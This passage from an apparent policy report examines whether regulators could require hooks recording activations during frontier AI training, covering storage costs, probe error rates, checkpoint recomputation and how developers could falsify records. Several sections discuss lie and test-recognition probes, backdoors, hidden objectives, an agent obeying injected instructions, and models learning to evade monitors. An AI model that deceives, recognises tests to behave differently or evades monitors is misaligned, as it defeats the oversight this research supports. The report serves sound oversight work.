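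ByteDance has gone further by running a recorder permanently. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which traces how data moves between chips in training jobs that use up to tens of thousands of them. Like DMI-Lib, it writes to a fixed-size circular buffer that a separate program empties. It found 90% of faults within 15 seconds. A job on 10,000 chips generates about three terabytes of traces a day, which ByteDance deletes after one day. Mycroft doesn't record activations, and its output of about 3.5 kilobytes per second from each chip is tiny compared with what recording them would produce.

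Nobody appears to have published the overhead of copying out raw activations during training at this scale. The percentages from small models are the best evidence available, and they could be too high or too low for frontier systems. Chips do more arithmetic per copied number when training large models, which should reduce the relative overhead of hooks. But thousands of chips work in lockstep, so one chip that pauses for its hook can delay all the others.

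Hooks must also survive interruptions to training. Deng and colleagues cite 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3, or about one every three hours. After each one, a developer typically goes back to the last saved weights and repeats the steps since then, so the record has to show which attempt counted. Liu and colleagues designed their files to stay readable up to the last complete entry if a run crashes. A regulator should ask for at least that level of protection, and developers will want proof that the hooks don't cause crashes themselves.

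### How much data would a full record contain?

Suppose the model in the imaginary run has 100 layers and each layer hands on 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. Engineers call this output the residual stream. Copying it after every layer takes

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes per token.

The total over 30 trillion tokens is about 98 exabytes, or 98 million terabytes, which would fill more than three million 30-terabyte hard drives. Even at $10 per terabyte, the drives would cost nearly $1 billion, more than four times as much as the chips. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would still leave 49 exabytes.

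The model computes far more than this. If each layer also had 128 attention heads, and each token attended to 4,096 earlier ones on average, storing the attention scores would take another 105 megabytes per token. That is 32 times as much as the residual stream, and would bring the total to more than 3,000 exabytes.

The link between chip and host could easily carry the residual stream. Spread over 50,000 chips and 90 days, 98 exabytes is about 250 megabytes per second from each chip, while the links on recent chips can carry tens of gigabytes per second. The rate is low because a huge model needs so much arithmetic for every token that each chip processes the equivalent of only 77 tokens per second. The small models in the overload test processed prompts much faster, so they could saturate the link.

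The data become difficult to handle once they leave the machines. A full record of the residual stream would produce about 12.6 terabytes per second across all the chips, and a storage system would have to take that in continuously for three months. *EROICA* (2025), a paper on finding faults in large training jobs, considers logging each chip's activity in detail, at 100 megabytes per second per chip. For 10,000 chips, that comes to one terabyte per second, which the paper calls "untenable". The residual stream record would produce data at more than 12 times that rate.

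Storing one layer's output for only one token in 10,000 would reduce the total to about 98 terabytes, which fits on four of those drives. Sampling whole texts would be better than sampling scattered tokens, because a token's activations depend on the text before it. If the average text has 4,000 tokens, the sample would contain 750,000 texts out of 7.5 billion.

Such a sample is good for tracking averages over time but poor for finding rare events. If only 100 texts in the run triggered a dangerous pattern, the sample would have a 99% chance of containing none of them. A developer could improve the odds by running a probe on every text and saving the activations whenever the probe's score is high, but this would catch only patterns that someone had thought to train a probe for.

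### Recomputing activations from saved weights

Much of this data doesn't need to be stored, because anyone with the saved weights and the text can recalculate it. Developers regularly save the weights in files called checkpoints so that they can resume training after a breakdown. Ordinary hooks are slow, but they are good enough for recalculating the data because this doesn't delay training.

Researchers already use hooks to gather summary statistics on activations. For *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), the team loaded published checkpoints and ran 5,000 texts through each one. They used PyTorch hooks to collect six kinds of activation and kept only statistics such as the mean and the maximum. To check that a few odd texts hadn't produced the extreme values, they repeated the scan on random subsets of 1,000 and 2,000 texts for four of the models and got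 similar results.

If the imaginary model used all its parameters for every token, it would have about 320 billion of them, and a checkpoint would take about 640 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take 640 terabytes over the run, about 150,000 times less than a full record of the residual stream. A forward pass takes about a third of the arithmetic of a full training step, so recomputing every layer's output for one token in 10,000 would take around 3,600 chip-hours and cost only about $7,000 at the price given earlier.

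Recomputation is less convenient for steps between two checkpoints. An inspector who wants the activations at step 10,500 can use the weights from step 10,000 or 11,000 and accept an approximation. Repeating the 500 training steps from step 10,000 would get closer, though rounding differences would still prevent an exact match. This would take about 54,000 chip-hours, cost about $108,000, and require the training data in its original order and the optimizer's two running averages for every weight. Storing those averages with full-precision weights brings each checkpoint to about 3.9 terabytes.

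Some useful signals can be computed from checkpoints alone, without any activations. Huang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters and deliberately introduced rounding errors into its attention. They then calculated how the weights at each point changed over the next 500 steps. By step 15,000 of the worst run, one measure of how widely these changes were spread had fallen to 51% of its normal value, while the same measure for the weights themselves was still at 96%. The loss was still improving then, and began to rise only around step 19,000.

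Huang and colleagues developed a shortcut that cut the calculation for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix from 3.6 seconds to 124 milliseconds on one chip. But they knew what was normal because they had trained a healthy copy of the same model for comparison. A frontier developer trains its largest model once and has no such copy. The fault was also numerical, and a dangerous change in behaviour might not leave a similar trace.

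### What to log, sample and recompute

The table gives the size of each kind of record for the imaginary run.

| Record | Size over the whole run | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten statistics per layer at every step | 4 gigabytes | Log in full |
| One probe score per text | 15 gigabytes | Log in full |
| A two-kilobyte gradient summary per text | 15 terabytes | Log in full if the slowdown stays near 1% |
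| One layer's output for one token in 10,000 | 98 terabytes | Log as a sample |
| Weights every 1,000 steps | 640 terabytes | Keep for recomputation |
| Weights and optimizer data every 1,000 steps | 3.9 petabytes (3,900 terabytes) | Keep if inspectors may need to repeat training steps |
| Every layer's output for every token | 98 exabytes | Recompute on request |
| All attention scores | More than 3,000 exabytes | Recompute on request, for selected texts |

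Storing statistics from every step is feasible, but the Beam team found that collecting them that often is an obstacle. A rule requiring them every ten steps would roughly match what some developers already do. Probe scores need a hook on only one or a few layers, and Gao's measurements suggest that the hook would add very little overhead. The developer would have to retrain the probe from time to time, though, because the model's weights keep changing during training.

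Saved weights, or checkpoints, offer the most benefit relative to their overhead when an inspector doesn't yet know what to look for, because the inspector can decide later which layer to read and which texts to use. Developers already create checkpoints, so a rule would only have to stop them from deleting too many. Checkpoints cannot fully replace the running log, since a disturbance that begins and ends between two of them may leave no visible trace in the later one.

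Reinforcement learning needs one more kind of record, because the model generates its own training texts with some randomness and an investigator can't recover them from a stored dataset. The developer would have to keep the texts, which are small, and record which version of the weights produced each one. Large systems often keep generating answers with slightly old weights while training moves ahead, so without the version number an investigator wouldn't know which checkpoint to load.

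## What would the recorded signals tell an inspector?

An inspector cannot tell from raw activations whether a model was lying or doing arithmetic. Somebody first has to build a probe for the property of interest and measure how often it is wrong.

### How activations become evidence

Google DeepMind built probes to detect people who ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Its method, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sets out, is fairly typical:

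1. Cybersecurity experts collect and label attack prompts, along with harmless questions that resemble them.
2. Engineers run every prompt through the model and save the activations from one layer, which gives a list of numbers *x* for each token.
3. They train the probe. The simplest kind learns a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *x*. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and averages the results over all *n* tokens, so that the score is (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*. Training adjusts *w* until attacks tend to score high and harmless prompts low.
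4. Using a second set of prompts, they choose a threshold. Any prompt that scores above it raises an alarm.
5. Using a third set, they count the errors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that don't.

The labels determine what the probe measures, and good labels can be hard to get. For the AI Office's hypothetical test-recognition probe, its experts could label 5,000 prompts as tests and 5,000 as ordinary use, but a probe trained on those labels might learn only what test prompts look like, whether or not the model treats them differently.

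The threshold depends on which errors matter more. Google's team counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because it wanted to flag ordinary users very rarely. A safety regulator might well prefer the opposite weighting, and the same probe would then raise many more alarms.

### False alarms when the event is rare

The probe that Google's team selected for further tests raised a false alarm on 0.7% of harmless coding prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks. Suppose those rates hold in general and one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A million prompts would then divide up like this:

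| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 91 | 6,999 |
| No alarm | 9 | 992,901 |

Only 91 of the 7,090 alarms, or 1.3%, are real. The probe correctly classifies more than 99% of harmless prompts, but there are so many of them that false alarms far outnumber real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 77, to about one in 11,000.

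The problem would be worse on training data. The imaginary run used 7.5 billion texts, of which perhaps 100 triggered a dangerous pattern. At the same error rates, the probe would raise more than 52 million false alarms while finding 91 of those 100 texts.

These alarms are still useful for deciding what to read. An inspector who read only the flagged prompts would read 0.7% of the million and find 91% of the attacks. Developers can also send doubtful cases to a slower check. When Google's team had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the prompts the probe was uncertain about, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. But a single alarm from a probe like this would be poor grounds for a fine or stopping a training run.

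### Why a high score can still mean a bad alarm

Researchers usually summarise a probe's quality with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, such as an attack, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC isn't measured at any particular threshold for raising an alarm, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still catch very few positives when false alarms have to be rare.

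Gao found an extreme case of this in an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent read material in which an attacker had hidden an instruction, and a probe used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would obey. The agent attempted each case ten times. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample was small, with two fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance.

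Monitoring an agent also involves repeated checks, which make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, over ten checks and 64.2% over twenty. A rule that capped false alarms at 5% would therefore have to specify whether the cap applied to each check or to a whole task, which might involve hundreds of checks.

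It also takes a lot of data to show that false alarms are rare. To be 95% confident that a threshold produces false alarms in no more than a share *α* of cases, a tester needs at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *α*)

independent safe cases, even if none of them crosses the threshold. That means 29 cases for a limit of 10% and 59 for a limit of 5%. In a test on an agent that used a web browser, Gao had only 23, and so set no threshold at all. The limit of one in 11,000 from the earlier example would require about 33,000.

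Gao's other results were better. In a test on spotting high-stakes requests, a monitor that used only the words caught 38% of them at the 5% setting, and adding activations raised this to 64%. Activations can help, but an operator could not have worked out how much from the AUROC alone.

### When does it help to look inside?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from internal access compared with more data or a larger probe. They gave the probe increasingly deep access in each of three audit tasks.

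Internal access helped little in estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Access to the internal layers reduced the error of the estimate by 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. A regulator checking a hiring tool for bias should ask for more queries rather than hooks.

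Access mattered much more when the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer. In this task, which used 1,500 small classifiers, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however much data it had. Averaged over the other settings, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last internal layer added 0.06 and the first added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it still carried details of the input that later layers had lost. The developer in this test substituted real activations from another input, so the result does not cover a developer that forges activations.

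For the remaining task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had that instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. These are the average results for probes that tried to pick out the lies:

| What the auditor had | AUROC |
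|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though one of the four models, Mistral, kept improving with deeper access. This is convenient for a regulator because hooks on one layer take very little compute to run.

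Auditors with internal access also did better in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had the training data too, the game is better evidence for broad access than for access to activations in particular.

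An auditor can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to behave badly, for example by giving them backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Comparing each neuron (a small unit inside a layer) before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A regulator who relied on the model's answers might have accepted that the knowledge was gone.

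Text may also become a poorer guide to what a model is doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models fully towards immediate safety uses, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, activations will become more valuable to inspectors even if probes don't improve.

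### Unfamiliar lies and very long prompts

The best lie probes in Goyal and colleagues' tests did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar kinds and 0.67 on new ones. In one new kind, a user expressed a harmful intent and the model then chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

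Training the probes on more transcripts lowered their average score on new kinds of lies, and giving them access to more layers did the same for the changed answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which was present whenever the models lied in the training transcripts. That instruction is absent when a model deceives without being told to, which is the kind of deception that most worries safety inspectors. Researchers can't easily collect labelled examples of this kind, because they would already need to know when the model was deceiving.

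Google's probes failed for a more mechanical reason. The team trained most of them on prompts of under 10,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, where large amounts of ordinary code surrounded the attacks. The simple averaging probe missed 99.13% of these attacks. A harmful request that takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt makes up one part in 1,800 of the average, so even a very high score for those tokens hardly changes the average. A probe that learns to give some tokens more weight than others still missed 87.88%.

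The selected probe calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3.03% of attacks. Another design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Even with the length problem solved, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up gradually over a conversation and 42% of attacks that another AI had rewritten as stories. Its overall weighted error was 2.64%, which hides both weaknesses. A regulator who asked for one accuracy number would probably receive a figure like this, so the rule should require a separate figure for each kind of attack.

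### Why there is no agreed unit to record

An inspector who doesn't know what to look for might want a general readout of the concepts active inside a model, but researchers disagree about how to produce one. One option is to read neurons directly. A typical language model has thousands in each layer, but early studies found that many responded to several unrelated things, so most researchers turned to learned features. They train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list, hoping that each entry stands for one concept.

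In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this detour was largely unnecessary. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata reports that about 90% of them in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

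Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and doubts that a single score matters much. The percentage depends on how many weak responses one counts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A strict judge might call those separate functions.

Others have reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's calculations can be described as compactly using neurons as using the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

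Even so, two competent people could label the same neuron differently. Shone and Dunlap describe one in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention John, so an inspector who relied on it would misread every record of the neuron.

Larger models may also give an inspector more to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any one token. A pseudonymous critic tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times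 as many as the smallest. This evidence comes from a short forum post, and it doesn't show that the neurons lack clear meanings. But if the trend holds, a neuron-by-neuron record of a frontier model would be very long.

If a developer keeps the weights and the texts, inspectors can compute neuron activations or features later, so preserving evidence doesn't depend on resolving the dispute. The dispute is a serious obstacle to a reporting duty, though, because requiring every developer to submit neuron activations, or the features from a particular type of autoencoder, would commit regulators to one side of an argument that changed considerably between October and December 2026.

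Probes avoid the argument, since they can use any pattern that separates the labelled examples, but they are not portable because the weights *w* only make sense for the layer on which the developer trained them. In another company's model, the 3,000th number means something else or may not exist. Goyal and colleagues had to train a separate probe for each of their four language models. When they used only the text of the reply, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so an access rule based on tests of one model could require too much or too little from another. Regulators could standardise the test examples and how developers count errors, but not the probe.

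### Who checks the interpretation?

Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism in a neural network. A later study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for them to be compared. Lan and colleagues argue that the field needs a way to audit its results before anyone relies on them in safety-critical work, and note that no standard method has been established yet.

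Some of the checks that Lan and colleagues recommend would suit a regulator. A probe should fail when its builder scrambles the labels, because one that still appears to work is picking up something irrelevant. The builder should also report both favourable and unfavourable cases. Probes carry a particular risk of confusing correlation with cause, so Lan and colleagues advise following them with an intervention. For instance, an inspector could suppress the signal that a lie probe reads and see whether the model stops lying. This requires an active hook, so a rule limited to recording would not allow it.

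Inspectors may have AI systems do much of the reading, as METR's investigators did, and those systems can misuse internal evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small Qwen model write 600 audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, varying the evidence supplied with each passage. When that evidence was only notes on the passage, the reports cited an average of 3.87 pieces of evidence. When it was readings from inside another model instead, they cited 10.13, but human reviewers rated their claims as less well grounded in the passage, at 3.25 out of 5 compared with 4.52.

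Yoo then gave the auditor internal readings from a different passage. In 39 of the 60 reports, the auditor still reached largely correct conclusions but seriously misused the irrelevant readings. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor could get the answer from the passage itself, so its misuse of the readings could easily go unnoticed, and a stronger model might do better. A regulator could repeat this test with little effort by adding some mismatched readings to an auditor's file and checking whether the auditor objects.

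It is harder still to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say they think interpretability is necessary for any credible claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities, but they also write that the field lacks agreed standards and clear signals of success. A probe that raises no alarm shows only that, on the prompts tested, the model's activations did not resemble the examples it was trained to flag. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase could go undetected through millions of such prompts. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid the alarm while keeping the behaviour.

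### What could a regulator ask today?

Regulators can already use hooks to investigate a specific behaviour if good labelled examples of it exist. A regulator could ask what share of known cyberattack prompts a developer's monitor misses, and at what false-positive rate. Ideally, it would supply its own test prompts and keep them secret until the inspection. It could also ask a developer to use probes to rank a large set of transcripts, so that investigators read the most suspicious ones first. Comparing two versions of a model can produce leads about hidden behaviour, or about knowledge that a developer says it has removed, but an inspector should confirm these leads by testing what the model does.

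No hook can currently certify that a model is honest or safe. Hooks also cannot yet support a single legal limit on "deception" for all companies, because each company's probe has its own scale and errors. Treating a high score as proof that a model intended to deceive would also be risky, especially in situations unlike those in the probe's training data.

The AI Office's imaginary investigation falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose its probe separates tests from ordinary prompts, even tests written in an unfamiliar style, and the model behaves worse when the experts suppress the signal. That would be a good reason to distrust the developer's safety tests and demand new ones. If the probe found nothing, the model might still recognise tests in a way that the 10,000 prompts did not reveal.

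## Could a developer disable or falsify the hooks without being caught?

A developer probably could at present, because it writes the training code, controls the machines and stores the records. Unlike the engineers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust, an inspector who receives hook readings from the developer has no independent measurement to compare them with.

The record could be wrong in four ways:

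- Absent: the developer never switched the hooks on.
- Selective: the hooks ran for only part of the training, or the developer handed over only some of the readings.
- Altered: somebody changed the readings.
- Substituted: the readings are genuine but come from a different training run, perhaps a smaller or cleaner one.

A substituted record is especially hard to detect, since every number in it is real.

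### Signed and chained logs

The cheapest safeguard is a signed, hash-chained log, which makes it difficult to change a record after the fact. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone changes the file. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so a change to entry 500 would alter the hash of every later entry. The developer also signs the entries with a secret key, which shows where they came from.

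Someone outside the company must hold a recent hash, or the developer could alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain. Storing a 32-byte hash for every step of the hypothetical 90-day run on 50,000 chips would take about 32 megabytes. If the developer sent its latest hash to a regulator every hour, it could secretly rewrite at most the last hour of the log, and the regulator would learn nothing about the model from the hashes.

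Such a log would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in, because hashes stored elsewhere would have revealed any later edits to the agents' message board. But a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, that the hooks were on, or that the readings came from the right run.

### Matching the program to its source code

Inspectors read source code, but chips run a compiled program. A developer could therefore show inspectors source code that contains the hooks but run a program without them.

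Reproducible builds make it harder to disable or falsify the hooks without being caught. The developer uses a fixed compiler version, libraries and settings, so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. The inspector compiles the code independently and checks that the result has the same hash as the developer's program.

Comparing builds is harder for AI training code because some compilers time several versions of a kernel on the machine and keep the fastest. Two builds of the same source code can therefore differ without any tampering, unless the developer records those choices and reuses them. A match also shows only that the program came from this source code, not that the chips ran it.

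### A neutral platform that records the run

To establish what the chips ran, a regulator could have someone else run them. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe an open-source platform that trains models for its users and issues a signed record of each job. They call the record an AI bill of materials, by analogy with a manufacturer's list of parts. The platform works as follows:

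1. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and the training settings through a restricted interface. It cannot log in to the training machines or run its own code on them.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and notes the software environment, the settings and the use of resources.
3. It hashes the dataset, the trained model, the logs and the other files, then signs the list of hashes.
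4. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a file matches the record.

The record took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The training jobs were very small and ran on a single computer with a consumer graphics chip.

The restrictions would be a much bigger problem for frontier developers than the overhead. AIBoMGen is a proof of concept that accepts only approved workflows for two basic kinds of task because, as Vandendriessche and colleagues explain, users who could run their own code might bypass the recording. Frontier developers, however, write their own training code and change it often. The platform would also record a poisoned dataset accurately but would not detect the poisoning, and anyone who stole its signing key could forge records.

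The paper suggests future work on "safe trainers", which are popular AI frameworks with a standard interface that outside tools could use to monitor and verify training. This is close to a hook requirement, but it would still need some proof that the developer hadn't modified its copy of the framework.

### What trusted hardware can attest

Trusted hardware can supply part of that proof. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data even if someone has compromised the operating system. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how such a chip can produce signed measurements. Applied to training code, attestation would go roughly like this:

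1. The chip holds a secret key, and the inspector has the matching public key.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the program that it has loaded.
3. It signs the hash with its secret key.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

Together with a reproducible build, this would link the source code the inspector read to the program the chip loaded. A developer could no longer remove a hook without changing the hash. But each legitimate code change would also produce a new hash that somebody would have to approve, perhaps in the middle of a run.

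Attestation shows which code ran on a particular chip, but it can't rule out other runs elsewhere. Suppose a developer has 60,000 chips and supplies signed reports from 50,000 of them. Even if every report is true, the inspector still doesn't know what ran on the other 10,000. O'Gara and colleagues warn of such selective reporting when inspectors don't know which devices belong to a cluster.

Attesting a whole frontier training run is also difficult. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that trusted environments on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across several chips, but the claim relied on older work, and NVIDIA had said it planned to add support. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls full-scale training inside a trusted environment "often impractical". It proposes a small trusted core that holds the model's state and randomly rechecks calculations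 done by fast, untrusted chips.

Models in use are an easier case. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), NVIDIA has publicly documented trusted execution for its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four AI vendors the paper examined offers trusted execution through its API. The paper estimates that vendors could adapt existing systems to comply with a mandate within two to three years.

### Checking a training transcript

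An inspector can test a developer's account directly by repeating some of the training. The developer must first keep a training transcript, a record of the data, code, settings and saved weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this idea for regulators from an earlier method for proving who had trained a model. The proposal has five steps:

1. At random moments during training, firmware on a chip copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy where the developer cannot change it. The timing is random so that the developer can't swap in other weights just beforehand.
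2. The developer saves the settings, the training data in order, and the full weights at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the inspector hashes of this transcript, which commits it to one version of events.
4. The inspector chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one and repeats the training between them. If *W* is the later set of saved weights and *W′* is the inspector's result, the segment passes when the distance ‖*W* − *W′*‖ is below a small tolerance *ε*.
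5. The inspector checks that the weights hashed by the chips also appear in the transcript, which ties the paperwork to the hardware.

The developer would not have to hand over its data or weights. Shavit suggests running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

A verified transcript also makes hook readings easy to check. The inspector can recompute a small sample of activations and compare them with the developer's log, so a developer who falsified the readings would have to falsify the transcript too.

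### How many segments must an inspector repeat?

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

Each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on an honest segment, and the developer escapes detection only if all *k* checks land on honest segments.

The imaginary run has about a million steps. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it divides into 1,000 segments, each of which would cost about $216,000 to repeat. The table gives the chance of catching the developer.

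| False segments out of 1,000 | 22 checks ($4.8 million) | 100 checks ($22 million) | 300 checks ($65 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 20% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 26% |

The formula slightly understates the chance of detection if the inspector never picks the same segment twice. If one segment is false, checking 300 different segments would have a 30% chance of finding it.

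Sampling is therefore good at exposing a largely invented transcript but likely to miss a few false segments, which may be enough to do harm. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can plant a backdoor with only a few training examples.

Checking single updates during training, while the weights are still in memory, avoids repeating whole segments. The system Liu and Sharma built in *Training Witnesses* (2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the optimizer's data and the training text. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next. The system repeats a random 1% of updates to check them and writes everything to a signed, hash-chained log.

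If a developer used undeclared text in 300 updates, this sampling would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. For ten updates, the chance would be about 10%. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It made training the largest model on two chips take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown in the imaginary run would cost $41 million.

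The checking program runs on the developer's own machines, which is the system's main weakness. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it. That may be reasonable for the academic leaderboard they built, but a frontier developer would have far more to gain from tampering with the program.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for this assumption. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove each training update was done correctly on the declared data, then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. But these methods are very slow. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The imaginary model is 32,000 times larger, so if the time grew in proportion to size, each update would take up to nine hours instead of 7.8 seconds.

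### Why honest runs don't match exactly

Even if nobody cheats, a repeated segment usually differs slightly from the original, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders.

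An inspector can allow for these differences by measuring their normal size. In *OVIG* (2026), Su, Yao and colleagues repeated honest training on ten kinds of chip and recorded how far the gradients differed. They set the limit for their tests of cheating at three times those differences. The developer must commit to its saved states before it learns which intervals the inspectors will repeat.

The method caught every case of cheating in the tests, even with 2,000 steps between saved states, and added 14.3% to the computation. However, Su and colleagues designed it for adapting finished models, and their main language model had only 4 billion parameters. It also cannot detect changes small enough to stay within the limit.

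The tripled limit wrongly rejected up to 0.1% of honest intervals in most of the tests that reused it under new conditions, and 1.1% in one case where the training data changed. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest developer would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 independent checks. Regulators should therefore investigate a single mismatch before imposing a fine.

Developers can also eliminate the differences. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that performs every sum in a fixed order. They published the training data, the weights from every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get the same bits.

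On 48 chips, this software ran about five times slower than an optimised PyTorch version, or nearly seven times slower with hashing included. A fivefold slowdown would raise the cost of the imaginary run to more than $1 billion in chip time. The team expects to remove most of the hashing delay by moving that work onto the chips.

Exact repetition adds less overhead if the inspector uses the same kind of chip as the developer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that rewriting kernels to add numbers in a fixed order reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. It also reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made a frontier training system deterministic from end to end, so at least one large developer has found this practical.

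The inspector may not need the same chips as the developer. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, provided the inspector knows which chip the developer used. The software succeeded in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. But a full training step also involves other calculations and communication between chips.

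### Could a developer invent a convincing transcript?

A developer that knows a model's true training history could try to construct a false history that leads to the same weights, and might spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Shavit left open how to design a provably secure check, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the earlier method that Shavit's proposal builds on.

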